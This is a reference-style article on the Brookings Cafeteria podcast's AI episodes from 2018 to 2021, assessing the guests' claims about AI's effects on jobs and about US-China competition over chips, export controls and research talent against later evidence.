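# The Brookings Cafeteria podcast and its episodes on artificial intelligence policy

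## What was the Brookings Cafeteria, and which episodes were about AI?

The Brookings Cafeteria was the interview podcast of the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit public policy think tank in Washington, DC. It ran from August 2013 to March 2022, hosted by Fred Dews of the institution's communications staff. Most guests were Brookings scholars explaining their own work, on topics as varied as the Senate filibuster and Boko Haram. At least twelve of the more than 430 episodes were about artificial intelligence (AI). Those twelve date from May 2018 to February 2021, before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

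### History and format

The first episode, Brookings' *Much of What We Think about Privacy, Liberty, Security and Threat* (2013), came out on 30 August 2013. Dews interviewed Benjamin Wittes, a Brookings senior fellow and co-founder of the national security blog Lawfare, about government surveillance and whether liberty and security really conflict. New episodes followed roughly every two weeks. By September 2014 Dews had interviewed 26 more Brookings experts, according to Brookings' (2014) review of the first year. In 2015 the show won an Academy of Podcasters award for news and politics.

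Dews was a generalist. His biography on The One Way Ticket Show (2015), another interview podcast, mentions degrees in foreign service, public policy and US history, and fourteen years as editor of the Brookings website. He ended the Cafeteria, by then a weekly show, on 25 March 2022. His last guest was John R. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general and then president of Brookings, who spoke mostly about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At the end of the transcript from Brookings (2022), Dews tells other podcasters that a host is lucky to be in the booth and should ask what the audience would ask if it could.

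The AI episodes mostly follow that advice. A typical one ran for about half an hour. Three from the spring of 2020 lasted 29, 38 and 29 minutes, according to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Brookings Cafeteria*. One long interview filled most of the time, and a short item by somebody else usually followed, often on an unrelated subject. Brookings' *How Will Automation Impact Middle-Class Jobs?* (2020), for example, moves from automation to the next recession and then to a student's question about the filibuster. Occasionally the short item was also about AI. A December 2019 episode introduced Ottawa Sanders, a new postdoctoral fellow working on AI and nuclear proliferation, after the main guest (Brookings, 2019).

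In at least nine of the twelve episodes, the interview centred on a new book, paper, set of policy proposals or, in one case, website from the guest or Brookings, and this shaped the questions. In Brookings' *AI, cybersecurity, and the future of geopolitics* (2018), Dews thanks John Villasenor, a professor of engineering, law, public policy and management at the University of California, Los Angeles, for suggesting the topic. He then asks what AI is, where people encounter it in daily life and how things stand in the United States and China. Villasenor predicts that AI systems will fight the cyber battles of the future "at light speed", too fast for a person at a keyboard. Dews moves on to elections without asking what he based the prediction on.

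Dews came close to objecting once. Villasenor had argued that AI is not a zero-sum game, in which one country's gain is another's loss. He had also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and Dews asked how the two views fit together. Villasenor answered that economic and military strength both matter and that technology still benefits people across borders, and Dews did not pursue the point.

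Other people sometimes conducted the interviews, and they could be tougher or more technical. Marcus Casey, an economist, interviewed James Bessen of Boston University about a paper on automation in the Netherlands and asked about age groups and lengths of unemployment, which a generalist might have skipped. Wittes was the most persistent. Brookings' *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020) is a rebroadcast of a Lawfare Podcast episode. When Allen and Darrell West, a Brookings vice president, blamed biased software on unrepresentative data, Wittes replied that a designer's own prejudices could get into a system before any data did, a kind of challenge that nobody put to Villasenor in 2018.

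An episode is good evidence of what a guest believed at the time and how they argued for it, but weak evidence that they were right, because hardly anyone in the room was trying to show otherwise. To judge that, a reader needs the study behind the interview, if there is one. The transcripts also need some care because they contain mishearings. One gives Nord Stream 2, the Russian gas pipeline, as "Norstrom too".

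### The AI episodes

Nearly all of the twelve episodes cover one of four subjects. The largest group is about work. It starts with Brookings' *How artificial intelligence will change the future of work*, an interview with West dated 18 May 2018 in the show's own feed, kept by Brookings (2018). Mark Muro of Brookings' Metropolitan Policy Program came on twice in 2019, for Brookings' *How automation and AI are redefining work* (2019) and Brookings' *AI will affect better-paid workers, but will it displace them?* (2019). Bessen's interview came a month after Muro's second.

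Alina Polyakova, a specialist on Russia, raised the subject of deepfakes in Brookings' *Will Russia hack the 2018 midterms?* (2018). Deepfakes are video or audio that software has made or altered so that people seem to say or do things they never did. Only part of the interview is about AI, but the table includes it because Polyakova called the Russian campaign of 2016 "yesterday's game" and expected AI to drive the next one. Villasenor discussed deepfakes for a whole episode the following summer, in Brookings' *Don't be fooled by deepfakes*.

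Two special editions from spring 2020 covered rivalry with China, Brookings' *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions* (2020) and Brookings' *Technology competition between the US and a Global China* (2020). Lindsey Ford, a foreign policy fellow, interviewed the guests in both. Chris Meserole, a guest on the second, returned three days later for Brookings' *Techstream* (2020), about a new Brookings site meant to get technologists and policymakers talking to each other. The Allen and West rebroadcast touches on the rules that AI needs, and Brookings' *Proposals to meet global challenges in artificial intelligence and technology regulation* (2021) is entirely about them.

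| Date | Title | Main guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2018 | How artificial intelligence will change the future of work | Darrell West | West's book on robots, AI and the meaning of work |
| 19 October 2018 | Will Russia hack the 2018 midterms? | Alina Polyakova | Election interference, deepfakes and targeted disinformation |
| 14 December 2018 | AI, cybersecurity, and the future of geopolitics | John Villasenor | What AI is and why states compete over it |
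| 8 February 2019 | How automation and AI are redefining work | Mark Muro | Research on automation and jobs |
| 16 August 2019 | Don't be fooled by deepfakes | John Villasenor | Deepfakes and the 2020 election |
| 20 December 2019 | AI will affect better-paid workers, but will it displace them? | Mark Muro | AI and better-educated workers |
| 17 January 2020 | How will automation impact middle-class jobs? | James Bessen, interviewed by Marcus Casey | What happens to workers when a firm automates |
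| 28 April 2020 | Global China's advanced technology ambitions | Saif Khan and Remco Zwetsloot, interviewed by Lindsey Ford | China's aim of leading in technology |
| 5 May 2020 | Technology competition between the US and a Global China | Tom Stefanick and Chris Meserole, interviewed by Lindsey Ford | US–China technology rivalry |
| 8 May 2020 | Techstream: Where technology and policy intersect | Chris Meserole | A new Brookings publication on technology policy |
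| 31 July 2020 | Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia? (rebroadcast) | John R. Allen and Darrell West, interviewed by Benjamin Wittes | Their book on AI policy |
| 26 February 2021 | Proposals to meet global challenges in artificial intelligence and technology regulation | Landry Signé and Joshua Meltzer | Technology governance and international cooperation on AI |

The table may be incomplete, especially for 2013 to 2017. It includes only episodes that are mainly about AI, which is partly a matter of judgment. It leaves out an episode of 5 June 2020 on digital evidence in criminal trials, which ends with a short introduction to Alex Engler, a fellow who studies the effects of AI on society, and one of 3 July 2020 on the power of the big technology companies.

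Five of the twelve episodes came out in the first seven months of 2020, after which the show rarely covered AI. Brookings' episode list shows none mainly about AI between late August 2021 and the end of the show; the closest is an interview about computer science lessons in schools. The most likely reason is that the topic had moved to another programme. On 6 August 2020, six days after the Allen and West rebroadcast, Benton, an American institute that follows communications policy, listed the launch of a new technology podcast by Brookings and Lawfare. Brookings now covers AI on that show, *TechTank*, which comes out every two weeks. Its 2025 episodes include *Measuring Black women's trust in AI*.

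### What the guests meant by AI

Wittes opened the 2020 interview by asking whether AI is distinct enough to make policy about. He pointed out that computers had been analysing large data sets for years and that the big platforms were already deciding which advertisements people see. According to the Brookings transcript, West defined AI as software that runs automatically, learns from material such as data, text or images, and uses what it has learned to make intelligent decisions. West said that intelligence, learning and adaptability set it apart from older technology. Allen added that the older systems made automatic decisions, whereas future algorithms would make autonomous ones.

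But the software that chooses advertisements also learns from data, so by West's definition it is already AI. Villasenor, who used the same criterion, gave as everyday examples Amazon's and Netflix's recommendations, Apple's assistant Siri, and the way Uber matches drivers to passengers. By either definition, most listeners were already using AI, and a law about "AI" would have covered a very large part of the software industry.

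Villasenor explained the idea with two chess programs. He told Dews that a computer that adds hundreds of millions of numbers a second is fast but not intelligent, because it repeats a rote task. He put Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in nearly the same class, because it worked by "a brute force or near brute force exploration" of the possible moves and people had spent many years programming it. AlphaZero, which Google announced in December 2017, started with only the rules of chess and taught itself to play at a high level in four hours.

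Villasenor's contrast is a useful introduction to the subject, but he drew it too sharply. Search is one of the oldest methods in AI, and most AI researchers would count Deep Blue as AI. AlphaZero also searches through moves. The main difference is in how the two programs evaluate positions. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's evaluation rules largely by hand, while AlphaZero learned its own way of evaluating positions by playing against itself. The four hours also refer only to elapsed time, during which Google ran the training on thousands of specialised chips and the program played millions of games.

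Dews concluded from the example that a machine need not be limited by what humans put into it, and Villasenor agreed. Two years later, West said that AI is only as good as the data that goes into it. Both can be true, because tasks differ in how a system can learn them. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can produce unlimited practice material for itself. Recognising a face or judging a loan application has no such rules, so a system has to learn from records of what people have looked like or done.

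The episodes about work use a broader term, automation. Bessen preferred this term, which in the Brookings transcript means a machine taking over tasks that people used to perform. It includes much software that does not learn. Bessen's own company once built a system that automated the production of the Sears catalogue, a 1,600-page book that hundreds of people had worked on twice a year. Bessen also noted that, besides automating tasks, AI can improve a product, make a new one possible or help a worker do a job better. Findings about automation therefore do not necessarily apply to AI, and the guests did not always distinguish between the two.

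None of these definitions mentions machines that write. West's wording is loose enough to include a modern chatbot, which learns from text, but the guests' usual examples were systems that sort, predict or recommend, with deepfakes the exception. In the October 2018 interview from Brookings, Polyakova told Dews that AI could already produce pictures of people who do not exist, and that most listeners would not have heard of deepfakes six months earlier.

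### Whose views the episodes carry

Brookings states on its episode web pages that each of its publications "represents the sole views of its author(s)". An episode is therefore not an institutional position on AI, and it would be a mistake to attribute West's or Muro's arguments to Brookings. Brookings also describes its supporters as "a diverse array of funders" in the same notice.

The rule is easy to apply to a guest like Bessen, or to Khan and Zwetsloot, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, not at Brookings. It is harder to keep in mind with Allen. Under the rule, the book is Allen's and West's alone, but listeners may well think Allen is speaking for Brookings, because he was its president and was discussing a book from its own press on its own podcast.

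The freedom of individual scholars also did not make the show independent of Brookings, which produced it, employed its host and most of its guests, and used it to present Brookings books, papers and, in one case, a website. Guests could and did disagree. Villasenor played down the idea that one country must win a contest over AI, while Allen expected mastery of the technology to define the struggle between the great powers. But they appeared in separate episodes, nineteen months apart, and neither had to answer the other.

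## What did the guests expect AI to do to jobs?

The guests on the labour episodes disagreed about how much paid work would remain and which workers had the most to lose. West thought society might have to stop organising itself around the full-time job. Muro expected the number of jobs to hold up, but in 2019 he gave two different answers about which workers technology would affect most.

### West's new definition of work

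Brookings' notes on the May 2018 episode summarize West's argument that robots and AI let people produce more in fewer hours, so society must change its definition of work. West gave more detail at his book launch four days earlier, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of Work* (2018). He suggested a 30-hour week, so that employers would hire more people, and proposed counting parenting as work. He cited Britain, where he said volunteers can earn credits towards social benefits. He also wanted to separate benefits from jobs and give people learning accounts to pay for new skills later in life.

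All this assumes that paid work will run short, and West's evidence for that was weak. He compared AT&T, which had 564,000 employees in 1962, with Apple, which had 116,000 in 2017 and was worth about 40 times as much. A company can evidently become very valuable with few workers, but the people it doesn't employ may have jobs elsewhere. West also cited a forecast by the economist Larry Summers that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 would be out of work by 2050, up from 12 percent. Summers made the forecast mostly by extending an existing trend and adding something for technology.

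West's most alarming prediction was that about half of young black men were likely to end up unemployed. He took the lowest estimate from five studies of automation and added it to these men's unemployment rate, which he put at 33 percent. The estimates ranged from 14 percent (the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries) to 54 percent (Bruegel, a European think tank). But the OECD's 14 percent refers to jobs that machines could largely do. West assumed, in effect, that all of those jobs would be lost and that everyone who lost one would be permanently out of work.

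The 30-hour week creates jobs only if employers still want the same total hours, and someone who now works 40 hours loses a quarter of their pay unless the hourly rate goes up. West acknowledged that the question of who would pay for his proposals "looms large", but did not answer it.

### Counting the tasks that machines could do

Muro gave a calmer forecast in February 2019, telling Dews that most people would be fine, especially those with a bachelor's degree. The study behind the interview, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton 2019), treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can do. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, had estimated the share of current tasks that existing technology could take over in each of more than 800 occupations. That share is the occupation's automation potential.

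Muro and his co-authors then combined McKinsey's estimates with data on who works in each occupation and where. If a town had 300 food preparation workers, whose automation potential is 91 percent, and 100 home health aides, at 11 percent, its average would be 71 percent, because there are three times as many food workers. The same method gives an average for an industry or for workers under 25. The average for the United States was 46 percent.

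About a quarter of American jobs, 36 million in 2016, were in occupations with an automation potential above 70 percent, which the authors called high exposure. They admitted that this cut-off was mostly arbitrary and that their own tests pointed to one between 75 and 85 percent, which would have put fewer jobs in the category.

Dews read out three of the most striking estimates: 87 percent for payroll and timekeeping clerks, 91 percent for food preparation workers and 100 percent for packaging machine operators. These figures are the share of the work that technology could do, not the chance of losing the job. Software could do roughly seven-eighths of the payroll clerks' work, so a company with eight clerks might keep only one. It might also keep all eight because the new system costs too much, or give them other things to do. Food preparation workers earned only about $23,000 a year, so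 a kitchen robot would have to be cheap to be worth buying. Even for packaging machine operators, whose present tasks could all be automated, somebody has to buy and install the equipment.

Automation can also raise employment in an industry. The report cites research on nineteenth-century weaving by Bessen, who was later a guest on the Cafeteria. Mechanical looms made cloth so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and the number of textile jobs rose.

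Muro told Dews clearly that the study did not measure joblessness, but earlier in the interview he had called McKinsey's estimates "probabilities", which makes it easy to think that it did. In the more careful written report, Muro and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one", and describe them as what is possible rather than likely.

On this measure, the most exposed people were often those already struggling. Occupations that require a bachelor's degree had an average automation potential of 24 percent, compared with 55 percent for other occupations. The average was 49 percent for workers aged 16 to 24, largely because so many of them serve food. It was 47 percent for Latino workers and 40 percent for white workers. Men's average was three points higher than women's, since more men work in factories and drive trucks.

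Smaller cities and rural areas were more exposed than big cities, especially in the industrial heartland. Among large metropolitan areas, Washington had 17.7 percent of its jobs in highly exposed occupations and Lakeland, Florida, had 28.9 percent. Dews linked this difference to education, since half of Washington's adults have a degree, compared with a fifth of Lakeland's. The link holds on average, but not in every case. In the same table, Seattle and Bakersfield, California, both have 23.2 percent of their jobs in such occupations, although 42 percent of adults in Seattle have degrees and only 16 percent in Bakersfield do.

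Muro added that the number reached about 55 percent in some industrial cities in Indiana, but he seems to have mixed up two measures. In the report, 55 percent is the average share of tasks that machines could do in places like Kokomo. Lakeland's figure on that measure is above 48 percent, so the gap between them is much smaller than he made it sound.

The study's best evidence against mass unemployment is that the United States gained 54 million jobs between 1980 and 2016, while computers spread through offices and robots through factories. The share of people in work also rose slightly. The losses were in the middle of the pay scale. Many factory and clerical workers ended up in lower-paid service jobs, and Muro now expected automation to affect those jobs too.

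### A different answer for AI alone

Ten months later Muro told Dews that AI would mostly affect better-paid, better-educated workers. The new study covered only machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data. McKinsey's estimates had combined robots, ordinary software and some AI, and Muro now thought this had obscured the distinct effects of AI.

The method came from Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. According to *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), Webb collected 16,400 AI patents and used software to pull some 8,000 pairs of verbs and objects from their titles, such as "diagnose disease". He then looked for matching pairs in the US Labor Department's descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Doctors get a match, for example, because they interpret tests to diagnose a patient's condition. An occupation's AI exposure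 rises with the number of matches and with how important the matching tasks are to the job.

Webb's method appealed to Muro because it relies less on experts' opinions. Its own weakness is that a patent describes what an inventor hopes to sell. The scores are also relative, showing how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) an occupation is from the average, which is set at zero. Market research analysts scored 3.03 and restaurant cooks −1.37.

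Brookings' online summary of the study, *What jobs are affected by AI*, reports that workers with bachelor's degrees have more than five times the exposure of those who finished only high school, based on scores of 0.21 and 0.04. But zero on this scale means average exposure, not none, so the ratio is meaningless. People who never finished high school scored 0.00, and the same reasoning would make graduates infinitely more exposed than them. The difference between degree holders and high school graduates is 0.17 of a standard deviation, which is small.

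The differences between occupations are much larger:

| Occupation group | Automation potential (January 2019) | AI exposure (November 2019; average = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 81% | −0.92 |
| Production | 79% | 0.84 |
| Office and administrative support | 60% | −0.34 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 56% | 1.48 |
| Computer and mathematical | 37% | 1.04 |
| Education | 18% | −0.37 |
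| Business and financial operations | 14% | 0.64 |

Both results can be right because automation potential and exposure to AI are different measures. A kiosk can take a burger order without learning from data, so food service has high automation potential and little exposure to AI. A financial analyst's forecasting is hard to write down as rules, but an AI system can learn to do it from past data. Factory work scores high on both measures.

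A job's exposure to AI also does not show whether the technology will replace the worker or help. Muro told Dews that he preferred the word "involvement" for this reason. Webb was more pessimistic because robots and office software had mostly hurt the workers whose jobs they affected. The second study contradicted the reassurance that Muro had offered graduates in February.

### Retraining, and the case of the radiologists

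Muro's remedies changed much less than his findings. In February he wanted the government to run the economy at full employment, because people who lose their jobs find new ones more easily when jobs are plentiful. He also noted that firms automate most during downturns. He wanted workers to retrain throughout their careers, with more help for those who lose their jobs, including subsidised hiring, and support for hard-hit towns. In December he repeated the call for retraining and added wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

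Muro explained that AI only makes more urgent what the economy needed anyway. This is reasonable, but it means that neither study is much of an argument for retraining. The case for retraining depends on whether it works, and Muro gave Dews no evidence on that in either interview.

By July 2020 West sounded more like Muro. In the rebroadcast interview from Brookings, he said he worried less about lost jobs than about a mismatch between the new jobs and people's skills. He expected that people would have to upgrade their skills at 30, 40, 50 and 60. He also said radiologists were "at risk" because AI could read scans quite accurately. Wittes joked that they would all have to retrain as ethicists, one of the jobs West expected to grow.

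West was again treating the automation of one task as the automation of a whole job. Muro and colleagues had already discussed radiologists in November 2019, drawing on work by the economist Ajay Agrawal and co-authors. Reading images accounts for only two of the 29 tasks in the Labor Department's description of a radiologist. If machines did that part, radiologists could spend more time advising other doctors, and their number might even rise. Counting tasks this way understates the threat, since reading scans surely takes up more than 7 percent of a radiologist's day. But it has been more accurate than West's reasoning so far, as American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

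### What has happened to employment

The clearest evidence of harm concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment after ChatGPT's release. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 16 percent relative to other jobs. Employment among experienced workers held steady. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping somebody do it, a distinction Muro's study had left open.

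Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the paper in August with data up to June. They still found no widespread job losses across the economy, but the gap for young workers had grown to 19 percent. This gap compares employment of young people in more and less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of those in exposed jobs were laid off. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at about 89.

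Neither of Muro's studies predicted this pattern. The first found young workers vulnerable because of their jobs in food service. The second found that exposure peaked in mid-career because the exposed jobs require experience. Both methods score occupations, so they don't show whether an employer will do without junior programmers or senior ones. The first report also suggested training young people for the jobs least open to automation, and it put software developers' potential for automation at 8 percent. A school-leaver who took that advice in 2019 and trained as a developer would have graduated into an occupation where the youngest workers have since lost ground.

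Some economists doubt that AI is the cause, because interest rates rose sharply at about the same time and made firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that higher rates affect employment in general but poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Using the government's monthly household survey, they found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but don't count as unemployed did not change the result.

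The two findings are compatible, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed either. If this is happening, the mismatch West described is closer to the truth than his earlier fear of mass joblessness, though in this case the graduates have the skills and there are too few openings.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also finds that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer people are leaving their jobs too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily has not changed any differently from that at other firms.

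Muro's calm about total employment has therefore been justified so far, but his timetable was too slow. The January 2019 report relied on McKinsey's forecast that the economy would take at least a few decades to feel the effects of the emerging technologies. In the May 2026 Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?*, the economist Alexander Bick said that 43 percent of American workers already use generative AI in their jobs. Bick and his co-authors found no effect on employment by industry, but he warned that this result could hide trouble for people early in their careers.

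Brookings scholars still accept Muro's second finding, but their attention has shifted to who decides how firms use AI. Molly Kinder, who was on the panel at West's book launch, now leads the institution's work on generative AI and jobs. *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table* (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes, 2025) names finance, media and customer service among the most exposed sectors. Kinder, Muro and their Brookings colleague Xavier Briggs coined the term "Great Mismatch" to describe the lack of unions in the jobs that AI will change most, where over 95 percent of American workers have none.

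Kinder's guest, the union leader Christy Hoffman, wanted employers to give notice before they bring in AI and to pay more when they dismiss people. She was sceptical of "training for training's sake" and feared that employers would rather hire cheaper newcomers than retrain their existing staff. Muro and West had talked at length about what workers should learn but said very little about whether employers would hire them afterwards.

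## What did the episodes say about China, chips and war?

Villasenor and Allen disagreed about how far AI is a contest between countries. In April 2020, between their two interviews, Saif Khan of Georgetown University proposed a way to keep China dependent on foreign computer chips. The United States has since adopted much of his proposal and gone further than he advised.

### Shared benefits and military advantage

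Villasenor used mainly civilian examples to argue that AI is not a zero-sum game. If AI helps a company in one country discover a drug, patients elsewhere can take it too, and better storm forecasts also help people across borders. Military advantage is different because an air force gains little from better software if its rival's software improves just as much.

In the Brookings transcript, Villasenor said that future military strength will not depend on how many tanks a country has, and that AI will affect everything from disinformation to knowledge of the battlefield. He expected defenders to need AI to find the weak points in their own computer systems before attackers using AI did. A hostile state could interfere in an election by tampering with the vote count, or by using deepfakes and automated accounts that pass for real people to change what voters think of the candidates. He remained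 optimistic because he expected AI's benefits to far outweigh its harms, but he gave no estimate of either.

Allen worried about how China would use the technology. He told Wittes that China was the world's most sophisticated surveillance state, largely thanks to AI, enormous data sets and supercomputers. He said he had always favoured seeking cooperation with Beijing, but that democracies could not let China "dictate the technology of artificial intelligence". He did not explain what dictating it would involve or how to prevent it.

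### Khan's plan for chips

Three months earlier, Khan had described one way to prevent it, which relied on export controls, or government limits on selling certain goods or knowledge to certain foreign buyers. Most of the interview was about fabs, the factories that make computer chips.

According to the Brookings transcript, China had about 15 percent of the world's chip-making capacity in 2020, twice its share a little over a decade earlier. Almost all of that capacity was for outdated chips. The leading Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, could make small quantities of chips about five years behind the best. It had heavy state subsidies and engineers hired away from Taiwan.

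Catching up was hard because so few companies could afford to stay at the leading edge. Dozens had once competed there, but only Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC were left. Khan put the cost of one advanced chip factory at about $20 billion. Khan and Flynn (2020) are more cautious in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, putting the cost at more than $10 billion and noting that Intel was not yet making chips as advanced as Samsung's and TSMC's best.

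A fab also needs dozens of kinds of specialised machine, and China had to import the most advanced ones from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. A photolithography machine, which draws the circuits on a chip, cost about $120 million, and a fab needs several. Khan and Flynn estimated that the three countries had over 90 percent of the equipment market and China about 2 percent. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce the best chips.

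Khan therefore wanted the three governments to block sales of advanced equipment to China but keep allowing sales of most chips. Companies would still build new fabs to meet world demand, but they would build them in democracies. China was already spending over $300 billion a year on imported chips, more than it spent on oil, and would have to keep importing them. The sellers could then refuse chips to the Chinese military, to surveillance agencies and to data centres likely to do military work, while still supplying ordinary businesses.

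Lindsey Ford, the interviewer, asked how anyone would know what a chip was for, since the same technology often has civilian and military uses. Khan admitted there was "no precise solution". He suggested that any private company caught working with the Chinese military should lose access to all chips made in democracies, and hoped the risk of discovery would deter other companies. But such a severe penalty also gives companies a strong reason to hide their work with the military.

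Khan himself raised another problem, that the controls might push China to build its own equipment industry. He thought building one would be extremely hard in the foreseeable future, because Chinese firms would have to repeat decades of work that had cost their competitors hundreds of billions of dollars.

Khan opposed broad restrictions on chips partly because sales to China help pay for American research. He said that American chipmakers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm earned between a quarter and two-thirds of their revenue in China, so Chinese buyers were in effect subsidising the American industry. Equipment makers would lose Chinese customers under his plan, but he expected new fabs elsewhere to replace them. Khan and Flynn conceded that these companies could lose money in the short term and proposed joint research funding to compensate.

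### What the controls have done

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Until then, Washington had mostly acted against individual Chinese companies (Nordin 2023). The new rules covered the whole supply chain, including exports from allied countries. According to the Atlantic Council (2023), the aim was to undercut China's ability to make its own advanced chips.

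The equipment rules resemble Khan's plan, but the chip rules go well beyond the targeted limits he wanted. Khan and Flynn had argued that China should be able to keep buying chips for peaceful commercial use, because otherwise its own fabs would take over the market. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has an obvious reason to buy from Huawei.

The US government has changed the chip rules repeatedly since then. It tightened them in October 2023, after Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed just within the limits. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a later model for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

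The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). It also requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Singapore without importing it, which makes Ford's question about end uses even harder to answer.

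Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) is an episode of a newer podcast on which Dews is senior producer. In it, Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, said the controls were limiting the computing power of Chinese AI companies and slowing their progress. But he said they had also given China a strong incentive to reproduce almost the entire chip supply chain at home, from photolithography machines to specialised chemicals. He doubted that Huawei's individual chips would ever match Nvidia's, and said Chinese companies were trying to compensate by linking more chips together and making their models more efficient.

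This supports Khan's view that copying the equipment would be very hard. Six years later, Chan still named the Netherlands as the only source of extreme ultraviolet machines. Khan had treated the incentive to copy only as a possibility, but it has turned out to be strong. Chan also pointed out that China may not need the best chips, because chips that can run finished AI models cheaply and in large numbers would be very useful even if they were poor for training new ones.

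Khan and Flynn made two forecasts specific enough to check. They expected the Dutch ban on extreme ultraviolet machines to keep Chinese fabs from getting past the 7-nanometre generation of chips for the foreseeable future. (The number once described the size of a chip's features, but is now mostly a label.) SMIC reached that generation by August 2023, when Huawei used a SMIC chip in a phone. Chan described Chinese efforts to get further with older machines, including printing a layer of the chip in several passes.

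The other forecast was that equipment controls would cut China's share of world fab capacity, weighted towards advanced chips, from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. It assumed China would lose every fab able to make chips at 45 nanometres or below as its imported machines wore out. The 2022 American rules targeted much more advanced fabs, so they did not test this forecast.

Chinese AI models have stayed close behind American ones. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the other guest in June 2026, said estimates of the American lead ranged from three to 18 months. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The controls have clearly not kept China out of advanced AI, but they may have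 widened the gap. Test scores are also a poor measure of how many people a country has enough chips to serve.

### Keeping foreign researchers

Remco Zwetsloot, Khan's colleague and fellow guest, warned Ford that banning Chinese students would throw away one of America's main advantages. The Trump administration had considered banning all of them in 2018, partly out of fear that they would take technology home. In most scientific and technical fields, 85 to 90 percent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States stayed right after graduating, and 80 percent were still there five to ten years later.

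Zwetsloot accepted that some technology leaks to China, but argued that broad bans could make this worse. Companies that can't find enough specialists at home open laboratories abroad, sometimes in China, and students the United States turns away can go to Britain or Australia. He wanted Washington to coordinate with its allies and make it easier for graduates to stay. An Indian with a new doctorate faced a projected wait of 40 to 90 years for permanent residency.

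China was finding it hard to attract foreigners. *China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020) reports that a Chinese programme to recruit non-Chinese scientists and engineers enrolled only 390 in its first ten years. It also reports that from 2014 to 2018, about 90 percent of Chinese graduates of American doctoral programmes in AI stayed in the United States.

Those rates have held up fairly well. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, which argues for openness, reports that 83 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. But a stay rate counts only people who came, and the number of Chinese students at American universities has fallen since peaking at 372,000 in 2019. The United States may therefore be keeping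 a similar share of a smaller group.

### Is there a race?

Ford's next special edition, a week later, was about the wider technology competition. Its Brookings web page has no transcript, only a short description naming Tom Stefanick, a visiting fellow, and Chris Meserole, deputy director of Brookings' AI initiative. The page links to Stefanick's paper on China's electricity network but does not describe what either Stefanick or Meserole argued.

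Three days after the episode, Meserole also moderated a panel, which is transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2020). Panellist Nicol Turner Lee argued that the first country to build fast 5G mobile networks would lead in setting technical standards, and that leadership in AI would soon follow. If she is right and China built the networks first, it could dictate the technology, as Allen feared, because other countries' companies would have to build to Chinese specifications.

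By 2022 Allen was no longer sure that the United States could work with China. In the Cafeteria's final episode he told Dews that the joint statement China and Russia had issued that February, which promised cooperation on AI, "ought to send a cold chill" down people's spines. But he was inconsistent about China's part in the invasion of Ukraine. According to the Brookings transcript, he first said it was not yet known what the Chinese had known beforehand, and later that they had "clearly" approved it.

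Chan and Edelman both rejected the word "race" in June 2026. Chan said it was an oversimplification because the United States and China want different things. American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do any mental task a person can. China is more interested in using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Chan expected the United States to lead in software and China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles, because China can use them and collect data in the world's largest manufacturing industry.

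Edelman thought American politicians often used the race to justify policies they already wanted, while in China the idea was more deeply built into policy. He compared AI with 5G, where the United States built networks but depended on foreign hardware. He said some American companies were uneasy about Chinese AI models but used them because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones.

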